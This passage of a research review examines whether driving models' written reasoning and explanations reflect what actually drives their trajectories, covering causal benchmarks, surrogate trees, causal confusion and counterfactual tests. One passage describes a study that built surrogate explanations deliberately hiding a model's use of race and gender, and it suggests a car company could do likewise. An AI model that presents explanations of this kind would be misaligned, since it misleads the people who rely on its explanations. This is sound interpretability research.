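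The models then wrote new texts and planned new trajectories. The new texts consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on the images. The trajectories didn't always change to match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how common such cases are.

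### Does the model know what matters in the scene?

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether these models can identify which things in a scene affect the car. The benchmark sorts the visible objects in 850 nuScenes scenes into three groups. An object is active if the car would now be moving differently had the object been absent for the past two seconds. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second by doing something physically possible. All other objects are distractors. For example, when a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian at the kerb and a parked van, the light is active, the pedestrian is dormant and the van is a distractor.

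Nobody can observe what the car would have done without the light, so these labels are judgements. A language model proposed them, and people reviewed every scene and corrected 46% of them. A later check of 365 questions found errors in fewer than 1%.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions on causal discovery and Pearl's three levels of causation. It also has 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, such as one in which the light is red. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. The best driving VLA, ImpromptuVLA, reached 69.3%. Four driving VLAs scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%, even though it was built on a model from the Cosmos-Reason family. Some of the low scores may reflect formatting problems, because answers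 that the software could not parse counted as wrong. The researchers give this as the reason ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions about causes was almost unrelated to trajectory error, with a correlation of −0.1. When a question altered the scene, ORION planned nearly the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD did best, changing its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases.

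The questions are about recordings of human driving. A correct answer shows that the model can work out what affected the human driver's car, but it doesn't show what the model's own trajectory depends on. A model could answer every question correctly and still plan its trajectory using only the car's speed and past path.

### Why the experiments disagree about Alpamayo

Chembu and colleagues tested that dependence more directly with a masking experiment on one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five texts, one each calling for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text mattered, the model should have produced five different trajectories. They repeated the test with the images hidden, with the car's past motion hidden, and with both hidden.

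The replacement texts did not change the trajectories of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, as long as it had images. When the researchers hid the images, its trajectories began to spread, and when they also hid the past motion, the trajectories roughly matched the texts. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not change with the replacement texts in any condition. It also stayed the same when the researchers removed the model's reasoning but left the other inputs alone.

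This result could still be consistent with the KAIST study, where false decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of about half a metre across hundreds of scenes. That average could come from large changes in some scenes and none in others. One scene with a clear view and a green light may well be among those where the text has no effect.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues help show when a driving model's written reasoning explains its trajectory. They drove Alpamayo-1.5 on empty roads in the CARLA simulator and inserted their own sentences into its reasoning. As a check, they first reinserted the model's own text by the same method, and this did not change the planned paths. A sentence about a pedestrian or a car ahead then shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The planned path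 therefore changed in the direction each sentence implied. The effects added up during driving. After 5.9 seconds with inserted text about a car that wasn't there, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position.

They also put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The inserted text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane, because the obstacle was so obvious. But the self-driving car hit a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four trials, and a pedestrian near the kerb in all four. It had always stopped when the model wrote its own text. The simulated images are unlike anything in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

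Passing the text to the planner therefore lets the trajectory depend on the text but does not ensure that it does. How much it depends on the text varies with training and with the scene, since clear visual evidence can outweigh a sentence. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a design, yet swapping or negating the decision moves the newer model's path about six times as far. Its developers gave it additional reinforcement learning to align its text and actions. Nguyen and colleagues mention that it also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference. It remains unexplained why the text did not affect Alpamayo-1.5's path even when its images and past motion were hidden. Repeating the masking experiment on many scenes would show whether that result is typical.

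### Training the text to match

If training affects the link between a model's reasoning and its trajectory, developers can try to strengthen it. NVIDIA rewards Alpamayo for trajectories that match its reasoning. According to Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA added this reward because training only for reasoning quality had made the trajectories worse. NVIDIA has also measured how well the model's text and action agree, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it did not publish the method.

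Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (one of whom also works at NVIDIA) consider such a reward too weak, because a sentence can match the trajectory and still cite a pedestrian who isn't there. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), they had someone compare Alpamayo's written reasoning before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes, and found that the trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

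Their own model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a trajectory. A second model, called Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each part fits what came before. It checks five pairs: images and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. The main reward is

−(trajectory error) + Σ log(probability that the pair is consistent)

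where the sum runs over the five pairs. If Pinocchio gives every pair a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one pair drops to 0.1, the sum is −2.72. With equal weights, one broken link thus costs as much as 2.2 metres of additional trajectory error.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of the new model's outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only for accurate trajectories and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like the expert's. The new model's average trajectory error was only slightly higher than that of the model trained on trajectories alone, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both graded the consistency and labelled Pinocchio's training data, so the new model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini grades as consistent. Gemini's grades did agree reasonably well with those of human judges.

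Foutter and colleagues also used image editing to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognized the hazard and planned accordingly in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes, and both models failed in almost all of the 66.

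Foutter and colleagues also say that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could write a perfectly consistent account and still compute its trajectory without using the text. Their results show that developers can reduce visible contradictions. Testing whether the trajectory now depends more on the text would require editing the new model's reasoning by the method Manalu and colleagues used.

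### What written reasoning is good for

Written reasoning that doesn't affect a driving model's trajectory may still have helped to train the model. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that written reasoning may be most useful during training. A model can learn from explicit reasoning and later drive with a shortened version or none.

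The evidence that written reasoning improves planning is mixed. Song and colleagues found that training with reasoning made almost no difference to planning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both at NVIDIA, found in *Lost in Fog* (2026) that Alpamayo-R1's trajectory error was 11.8% lower when it wrote out its reasoning than when they limited the reasoning to a single token. The model may never have been trained with reasoning that short, which could account for some of the difference.

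The same study offers the developers' best evidence for a link between text and trajectory. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog or brightness changes to the images in 1,996 scenes. When the explanation changed, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. They call this a correlation, because bad images could disrupt both outputs separately. A correlation is enough, though, to use a changed explanation as a warning. With mild noise, the explanation changed in 79% of cases with a large shift in trajectory and in 4% of the other cases. A real car has no clean image to compare with, so this method would need a substitute, such as the explanation from a moment earlier.

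Yu and colleagues propose comparing the text with the trajectory and raising an alarm if they disagree, which requires no second image. Among the 100 outputs with reliable sentences, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. An automatic version worked best when it was given the car's position relative to the lanes, but false alarms were still common. The check also assumes that the sentence is reliable, and a third of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences were not.

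People can also read the text, compare it with traffic rules and notice when the model has misinterpreted a scene. This requires the text to describe the scene correctly, even if it doesn't guide the car. But Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo-R1 produced equally confident statements that the lane ahead was clear when its images were badly degraded. A passenger who reads "slowing for the cyclist" will also assume that the text guides the car. Making it do so would make that assumption more accurate, but any false sentence could then cause a crash, as the simulations with pedestrians show. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a trade-off that neither ORION nor Alpamayo-1.5 has solved. They suggest catching false statements before they reach the planner, or limiting how far text can override the camera input.

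## Why can an accurate explanation name the wrong cause?

Suppose a human driver stops at a junction because the light is red. A policy trained on recordings of such stops may have learned to stop when the car ahead stops, since there is usually a queue at a red light. A decision tree fitted to that policy may test a third condition, such as whether the car is already slowing down. The driver's reason, the policy's cue and the tree's rule can all differ and still fit the same recordings.

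Any two of the answers can differ. If the tree tests for a stopped car ahead, it describes the policy correctly and shows that the policy did not learn the driver's reason. If it instead tests the colour of the light, it matches the driver's reason and most readers would accept it, but it is wrong about the policy, which might drive through a red light on an empty road.

### A surrogate that reads brake lights

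A simpler example leaves out the human driver. A controller brakes whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 20 metres and ignores everything else. The log covers 10,000 time steps and also records the brake lights of the vehicle ahead:

| | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Gap under 20 metres (controller brakes) | 1,850 | 150 |
| Gap of 20 metres or more (controller doesn't brake) | 150 | 7,850 |

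A surrogate whose only input is the lights, and which brakes when they are on, agrees with the controller in 9,700 steps (97%). It brakes in 92.5% of the steps where the controller brakes, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.91, so the high agreement is not just due to braking being rare.

If an engineer switches on the lights of a vehicle 80 metres ahead, the surrogate always brakes and the controller never does. If the engineer disconnects the lights of a vehicle 10 metres ahead, the controller always brakes and the surrogate never does. Agreement is therefore 0% in both cases. In the log, the controller brakes in 92.5% of steps when the lights are on and about 2% when they are off. But when the engineer sets the lights by hand and leaves the gaps unchanged, the controller brakes in 20% of steps whether the lights are on or off.

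This log contains the right answer, because a tree that could also test the gap would match the controller perfectly. That changes if the gap is hard to measure. Suppose the log contains only a camera's estimate of the gap, which falls on the wrong side of 20 metres in 4% of steps, with half the errors in each direction. The estimate then predicts braking with 96% accuracy and the lights still predict it with 97%, so CART will test the lights first even though the gap is the true cause. A longer log won't change this, because both percentages stay the same.

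The log can't show which of the two rules the policy follows if the lights are on in exactly those steps where the gap is under 20 metres. Both rules then have a fidelity of 100%. They disagree only in situations that never occur in the log, such as lights on at 80 metres, and more driving of the same kind won't produce any. Statisticians call a question like this non-identifiable. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about the features a model uses. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, makes the general point that different mechanisms can produce the same evidence, even when the amount of evidence is infinite.

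Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should say an approximation of a model shows trends in its predictions, rather than call it an explanation. This seems right for a surrogate tested only on logs. But researchers can usually run a driving policy on altered inputs, and the brake-light rule would fail the first such test.

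### Many good models with different reasons

Many models can fit the same data about equally well but differ in which variables matter. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect". In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured it in driving. They used 2,131 short scenes from nuScenes and trained models to predict what the recorded car did, for example steering left at low speed. One group of models was 100 sets of boosted decision trees, whose performance differed by no more than 2%, and another was the best 32 of 116 neural networks. They then ranked the features behind each prediction with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs.

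The rankings disagreed significantly, for the readable trees as well as the networks. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. Their models predict human driving, so the result applies most directly to what researchers can learn about a driver from recordings, but the same difficulty arises when a surrogate is fitted to a policy's recordings.

To study policies that behave identically, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks on the same expert data from different random starting points. They used software to build a complete map of the states each policy could reach in a small simulated world, and kept the policies whose maps were identical. Feature rankings still differed between some of these policies. When the researchers changed the environment, a group of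 such policies voting together could be more robust than a single one, which suggests that the hidden differences affect behaviour once conditions change.

Researchers can list all the good small decision trees instead of relying on a sample. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) does this and calculates the minimum and maximum reliance on each feature among those trees. If even the minimum is high, every good tree relies heavily on that feature. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. The full rankings differed considerably on most of its datasets, none of which were about driving, although the top five features were often much the same. A single tree is therefore weak evidence about the order of importance. Comparing more trees still can't reveal a cause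 that is missing from their features.

### How the settings pick the cause

When several features would predict a policy's actions well enough, the researcher's settings help determine which one appears in the tree. Suppose a controller brakes only when the gap is under 20 metres and shrinking. In 10,000 steps, the gap is under 20 metres in 4,000 and shrinking in half of those, so the controller brakes in 2,000. The brake lights match its braking in 97% of steps, as before.

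If the tree can contain only one test, CART chooses the lights, because a test of the gap alone agrees with the controller in only 80% of steps. Two tests, one for the size of the gap and one for its change, would match the controller perfectly. But CART is greedy, so even with more depth it puts the lights at the top and adds the other tests below. With a depth of three, the tree can correct all its errors, including those with lights on at 80 metres. It then behaves exactly like the controller, even though its first test is irrelevant.

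Pruning can undo the correction. The tests below the lights test in the tree prevent 300 errors, 150 on each side. If the researcher requires every additional leaf to prevent at least 200 errors, CART removes all of these tests. It keeps the lights test, which prevents 1,700 errors with one additional leaf. The pruned tree is easier to read and still 97% accurate, but it no longer tests either of the real causes, only the lights that accompany them.

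The list of allowed features affects the explanation even more directly, since a tree can't test a gap that isn't on the list. A long list doesn't ensure that the tree uses the right features either. In the traffic-simulator study by Bewley and colleagues, trees that chose among 308 features were almost as accurate as trees given only the controller's own six, but this doesn't show that they chose those six.

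Lakkaraju and Bastani used the feature list to mislead people on purpose. They wrote a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, then fitted a surrogate that could not use either and had to use features people expect, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Their method works when the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the forbidden ones. In a user study with people from law and criminal justice, participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the rules if they saw the surrogate instead of the rules themselves. A car company could do the same with a policy that reacts to brake lights, by publishing a tree that uses only gaps and speeds. Engineers could also mislead people by accident, because they tend to list the features they think should matter.

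### When the policy itself has the wrong cause

The policy itself can also be mistaken, not only the surrogate. In causal confusion, the policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's actions but didn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of an imagined car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the light won't come on until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the network can't see the dashboard, it has to use the pedestrian as its cue instead.

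More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. The previous action predicts the next one well because experts rarely change actions from one moment to the next. Networks given this input needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In *Pong*, it improved predictions on held-out recordings but lowered the score in play.

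Their driving evidence comes from an experiment in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from a camera image and an overhead view of nearby road users. Some versions also showed the car's past path or a road map. The table gives the results for the overhead view that turns with the car. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert's actions on held-out data, and lower is better in every column.

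| Added to the overhead view | Perplexity | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Past path | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Road map | 1.010 | 2.99 | 4.12 |

When given the car's past path, the network predicted the expert better but crashed about twice as often. The results varied widely between runs, but the same reversal appeared with an overhead view that always had north at the top. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that explanation, but nobody altered the past path while the trained network was driving to see whether it was copying its own earlier motion. Adding the road map also made driving worse, even though the map contains no record of the car's earlier motion, so extra inputs can do harm in other ways too.

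### Finding the expert's causes by intervention

A standard method for finding the expert's real causes in the recordings tests whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The two real causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about the action, while the irrelevant variable added 0.027. The method fails because the previous state and action almost completely determine the present state, so even a real cause adds little new information.

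They therefore turned to interventions. First, they trained one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, and G is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and sets the others to zero. Each mask is a hypothesis about which inputs caused the expert's actions. Three inputs give eight masks, but the 30 inputs used for *Pong* give about a billion. The algorithm tries a few masks, records the total reward for each, estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and uses those estimates to choose the next masks. In another version, the expert says what to do in the states where the choice of mask affects the action most.

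On the valley task and a simulated hopping robot, both versions identified the correct inputs. The reward version took tens of episodes. DAgger, which also asks the expert for labels, needed hundreds of queries to do as well on the valley task and tens of thousands on the robot. In all three Atari games, testing masks by reward improved play considerably, while asking the expert didn't help. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the method on driving. Trying out a bad mask there could cause a crash, so the method would have to run in simulation.

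### Cars that stay stopped

Cars trained by imitation have a well-documented form of causal confusion called the inertia problem. Suppose a recording with ten time steps a second shows a car waiting 30 seconds at a red light. The driver stays put in 299 of those steps and sets off in one. A policy that stays put whenever its speed is zero matches the driver in 99.7% of these steps, but it never moves again once it has stopped.

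Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, observed this in the CARLA simulator. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of expert driving and counted the trips that failed because the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. Most of the best overall results came from networks trained on only 10 hours, because the additional hours contained mostly the same kind of driving.

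One remedy was to train the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image. This should make it rely more on visual cues related to speed, such as a clear road or a traffic light, and less on the speedometer. Some cars still got stuck, but the success rate in a new town with new weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic, it rose only from 54% to 56%.

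Training on the same data can also produce policies with different faults. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the random seed used in training. One often ran into other vehicles, and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. The recordings alone therefore don't determine what a policy will respond to or what a surrogate will test.

### Three remedies and what they change

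Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to select the causes before training the part that sets the car's speed. A network compresses an overhead view into 128 numbers. A statistical test then keeps the numbers that are Granger causes of speed, meaning their past values improve predictions of future speed. Only two passed, both mainly related to the vehicles ahead. The table shows how many of 100 simulated trips failed in the town where the researchers collected the training data.

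| Model | Stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Imitative Model, an earlier system | 40% | 25% |
| Causal model with two selected numbers | 6% | 14% |
| Same model with all 128 numbers | 4% | 18% |

Selecting causes can't explain most of the large improvement over the earlier system, because the version with all 128 numbers did nearly as well. Selection made a clearer difference when the researchers used only 100 samples to adapt both versions to a third town, where the causal version failed in 29% of trips and the other in 38%.

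Granger causality is also about prediction. It identifies real causes only if the data include everything that influences the outcome. Samsami and colleagues left traffic lights out of their data because there was usually a car in front near a light, so adding the lights would have made little difference. The same pattern may have led one of the planners studied by Motzkus and Bernhard to use a "car ahead" feature to evaluate traffic lights.

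Another approach hides objects at random during training, so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Park, Seo and colleagues introduced a version called OREO in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021). A separate network first learns to give similar parts of an image the same code, and policy training then hides all the parts that share a code together. They had found that a policy for *Pong* did poorly when they covered the scoreboard, although the score doesn't affect where the paddle should go.

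With 150 CARLA driving demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on trips with one turn and from 18% to 30% on longer trips with moving obstacles. Ordinary dropout, which hides single values without regard to objects, reached 59% and 26%. Much of the gain therefore doesn't require hiding whole objects. Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO doesn't identify causes. It spreads the policy's attention over all the objects, including irrelevant ones.

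In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used expert drivers' gaze as a guide to their reasons. They recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving. During training, a penalty made the network's internal activity strongest in the parts of the image the driver had looked at. The finished policy drives without gaze data. It improved on ordinary imitation by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. (The 76% in the paper's abstract is a comparison of this improvement with the next best method's.) The researchers trained only one network per method for this test, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

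They assume that irrelevant things don't affect where a driver looks, but concede that this isn't always true. Gaze shows where the driver looked but not what the driver noticed, and a glance at a cyclist doesn't mean that the cyclist affected the driving. The method also doesn't address the kind of confusion that the experiment in *Grand Theft Auto V* suggests, in which a policy copies past actions.

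Newer planners still have this problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to designs that pass the car's own motion straight to the planner, which can then plan without understanding the scene. It separates scene perception from the car's motion and reports that the planner relies less on that motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

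### A true explanation can look wrong

A car with the inertia problem may stay stopped after a light turns green. A faithful explanation would be "staying stopped because the speed is zero". This sounds absurd to a driver, and a passenger might conclude that the explanation software is broken. While the light was red, "stopped because the light is red" would have sounded much more sensible, but it would have been false if the policy was responding only to its own speed. An engineer who preferred that explanation would have missed the fault until the car failed to set off.

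Strange explanations can therefore be valuable. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that being able to explain a model's decisions improved understanding of the inertia problem. Park and colleagues mapped the internal activity of an ordinary imitation policy in a racing game and found that it was concentrated on the scoreboard and a small area around the player's car, and largely missed approaching cars. A map that highlighted the approaching cars would have been more reassuring, but it would have represented the policy's internal activity less accurately.

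Plausibility is an even weaker test if developers have trained for it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained their network to produce heat maps that resemble human gaze, and they present these maps as easier to interpret because they highlight cyclists and oncoming cars. Because of that training, the resemblance isn't independent evidence of what determines the steering.

An explanation that seems strange can also be false. An engineer who knows that the controller measures gaps would find the brake-light surrogate odd and would be right to reject it. A driver can judge whether "the speed is zero" is a good reason to stay stopped at a green light, but testing whether it is the policy's reason requires changing only the speed the policy receives and observing what it does.

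## Which tests show what a driving policy responds to?

Many driving networks contain an attention mechanism, which assigns each part of the input a weight that sets how much of its information reaches the later stages. Developers often display these weights as a heat map over the camera image. A bright spot on a cyclist doesn't show that the car slowed down because of the cyclist, since the later stages may not use the information they receive. To find out whether the cyclist affects the network's output, someone has to change the input and run the network again.

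### Covering what the network attends to

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tests which parts of a camera image affect a network's steering. The network assigns attention weights to 200 positions in the image. Kim and Canny scattered 500 random points over a heat map of these weights, more densely where the weights were high, and grouped neighbouring points into clusters. They then blacked out one cluster at a time and ran the network again. Blacking out a cluster had little or no effect on the steering for 62% of the clusters on one dataset and 58% on another. Kim and Canny expected many such clusters because attention has to cover anything that might matter. For example, it covers trees and bushes where road signs often stand, and later stages of the network determine that there is no sign.

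As they describe it, the test measures how much worse the network predicts the human driver's steering when a region is covered. This can miss an effect. If the human steered 2 degrees left, and the network outputs 3 degrees left with the region visible and 1 degree left with it covered, the error is 1 degree both times, even though covering the region changed the steering by 2 degrees. Comparing the network's two outputs directly avoids this problem. With either measure, covering a traffic light can show that the light matters at that moment, but not whether its colour does.

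Some planners receive a list of objects instead of an image, so a researcher can delete an object exactly. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with the planner PlanT 2.0. For each deleted object o, they calculated

R = max(Δv / 2.0, Δpath / 1.5)

where Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second and Δpath is the average shift of the planned path in metres. An object is relevant if R is above 1. If deleting a car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is 1.5. The divisors are so large because PlanT's plan also changes when the same objects are listed in a different order. In 1% of cases, reordering alone changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s. An object that slows the car by 1.5 m/s therefore counts as irrelevant.

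The researchers then checked whether PlanT's attention weights identified the relevant objects. On straight single-lane roads, the best method found the relevant object in 98% of scenes that had one. In scenes with two relevant objects, it found slightly under half of them. It also flagged many irrelevant objects. At a stricter setting, when it singled out one object on a straight single-lane road, that object was relevant only 28% of the time. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that attention favours whatever is directly ahead because PlanT learned from an expert program that sets its speed by the object ahead. At one intersection, PlanT gave high attention to a car ahead that was leaving the junction, but not to the one crossing its planned path.

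### Searching for an image that changes the decision

Instead of choosing what to remove, researchers can have software search for a small change that reverses a decision. An unrestricted search tends to find adversarial perturbations, which are changes to pixels that no person would notice. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, therefore search only among images that a generator network can produce. Their software divides a street scene into classes such as road, car and traffic light, and describes the appearance of each class c with a list of numbers z_c. It then adjusts these lists to minimize

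L(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ Σ ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²

Here S is the layout of the scene, G turns layout and appearance into an image, M is the model being explained, and y is the decision the researchers want M to reach. The first term is small when M reaches that decision. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the appearance close to the original z_c⁰.

*STEEX* explains a classifier that decides whether a car can move forward or has to stop, not a planner that outputs a trajectory. Its search for an altered image that reverses the decision succeeded more than 99.5% of the time, so which parts of the image had to change is more informative than whether the search succeeded. When Jacob and colleagues let the search alter only the traffic lights, turning a light green was enough for "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way. When only buildings could change, green or red gleams on the facades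 also reversed decisions. The paper's supplement mentions slight changes in road texture as another possible sign of spurious correlations. Small differences also appear outside the chosen region because the generator doesn't reproduce the original image perfectly.

STEEX keeps the scene's layout fixed, so it can't move objects. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) represents a scene as up to 40 blobs, each with a position, a size and an appearance, so its search can also shift, add or remove objects. In one example, a classifier predicted that the car could go left, and moving the parked cars on the left closer changed that prediction.

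They also tested whether such images help people understand a classifier that they had deliberately trained to have a flaw: cars on the left side of the road, as well as the right, could affect whether it allowed a right turn. Twenty participants saw example images with the classifier's decisions and the altered images, and another twenty saw only the examples and decisions. On new images, the first group predicted the classifier's decision correctly 70% of the time and the second 52.5%. When describing what they had learned, thirteen people in the first group mentioned the left side, compared with none in the second. The groups were small and the scoring of the descriptions was crude (it counted those containing the word "left"), but few studies of driving explanations test them on a deliberately introduced flaw.

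A generated image shows a scene similar to the original that would have led to the other decision. There may be many such scenes, and the search returns one of them. The image doesn't show how often the same change would alter the decision in other scenes.

### Changing how the scene unfolds

An edited image alters a single moment, whereas in a simulator an engineer can replay a scene with another driver turning off instead of going straight. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, vary many such things at once. Their method, CEMA, needs a model that can simulate how traffic might continue. Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes:

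1. CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 possible continuations. In each, it draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle from the planner's predictions, and the planner chooses the car's own actions.
3. It records whether the car changed lanes, and the components of its reward, such as travel time and collisions.
4. It splits each continuation at the point where the lane change began in reality, and describes each part with yes-or-no features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us".
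5. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from these features, and ranks them by weight.
6. To find the purpose, it subtracts the average reward in continuations without a lane change from the average in those with one.

If vehicle 1 slows down in 60 of the 100 continuations, and the car changes lanes in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40, CEMA gives slowing down a large weight. The passenger reads that the lane change will shorten the journey because vehicle 1 will be slower. A passenger can also ask what the car would have done if another vehicle had acted differently, and CEMA looks for a continuation in which that vehicle did.

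Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the planner IGP2, which searches through named manoeuvres. In the first of four scenarios, the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in and slows down to turn. In the second, the car enters a junction early because another vehicle has stopped to give way to oncoming traffic. In the third, it enters a roundabout without waiting because an approaching vehicle is about to leave. In the fourth, a vehicle stops to let it merge. CEMA's causes matched expert explanations in all four scenarios. They still matched when the researchers increased the first scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave 180 features. The experts were IGP2's developers, two of whom also worked on CEMA. They know the planner well, but their explanations would miss any fault they had overlooked.

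The ranking is based on correlations across simulations, some of which are as good as experimental evidence. The simulator draws the other drivers' destinations at random, so if the car changes lanes more often when vehicle 1 is going to turn right, the destination causes the difference. But a vehicle that is about to turn also slows down, and because these two features nearly always occur together, the regression has to split the effect between them. Separating them would require simulating a vehicle that slows down without turning. The comparison of rewards has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues liken it to a randomized trial, but the planner changes lanes when that looks advantageous, so traffic may differ between the two sets of continuations.

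In the user evaluation, 54 people first wrote their own explanations of the four scenes. Another 200 then rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best human ones. CEMA's scored about as high as the human ones, at roughly 3.3 out of 5, and slightly higher when nothing distinguished them from the human ones. Trust in automated vehicles rose a little after people read the explanations, but stayed low. These ratings measure how good an explanation seems, while only the simulations give evidence of whether it is correct. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) later combined such simulations with language models.

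### When the policy responds to the edit

If the steering changes when a black patch covers a cyclist, the network may be responding to the missing cyclist or to the patch, since real road footage contains no such patches. *What Do They See?* (2026) therefore fills the gap with realistic background to keep the edited scenes closer to the model's training data. Manalu and colleagues had people compare several removal methods before using one on driving VLAs. But an image that looks natural to a person may still be unlike the network's training data. Kenny and colleagues avoided this problem by physically removing a traffic cone from the scene, though this is seldom practical.

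Researchers can at least measure the effect of the editing artefact. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real camera frames and gave both versions to six driving policies. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones, so most of the removals worked. They also pasted the same kind of filled-in patch onto empty road. These sham edits had 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, which puts a rough limit on how much of the response came from the editing.

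Yang and colleagues also darkened the images to resemble night. This moved every policy's plan further than removing the pedestrian did, and three of the six policies planned to drive faster in the dark. The researchers treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan, which is debatable. A careful driver might slow down at night, although speeding up is harder to defend.

### When either cause is enough

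A car has stopped at a red light behind a stopped vehicle. An engineer edits the light to green, and the car stays put. The engineer then restores the red light and removes the vehicle, and the car still stays put. Both the light and the vehicle may still matter to the policy. The table shows what four possible policies would do.

| Light | Vehicle ahead | Either is enough | Only the light matters | Only the vehicle matters | Both are needed |
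|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stopped | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Green | Stopped | Stops | Drives | Stops | Drives |
| Red | None | Stops | Stops | Drives | Drives |
| Green | None | Drives | Drives | Drives | Drives |

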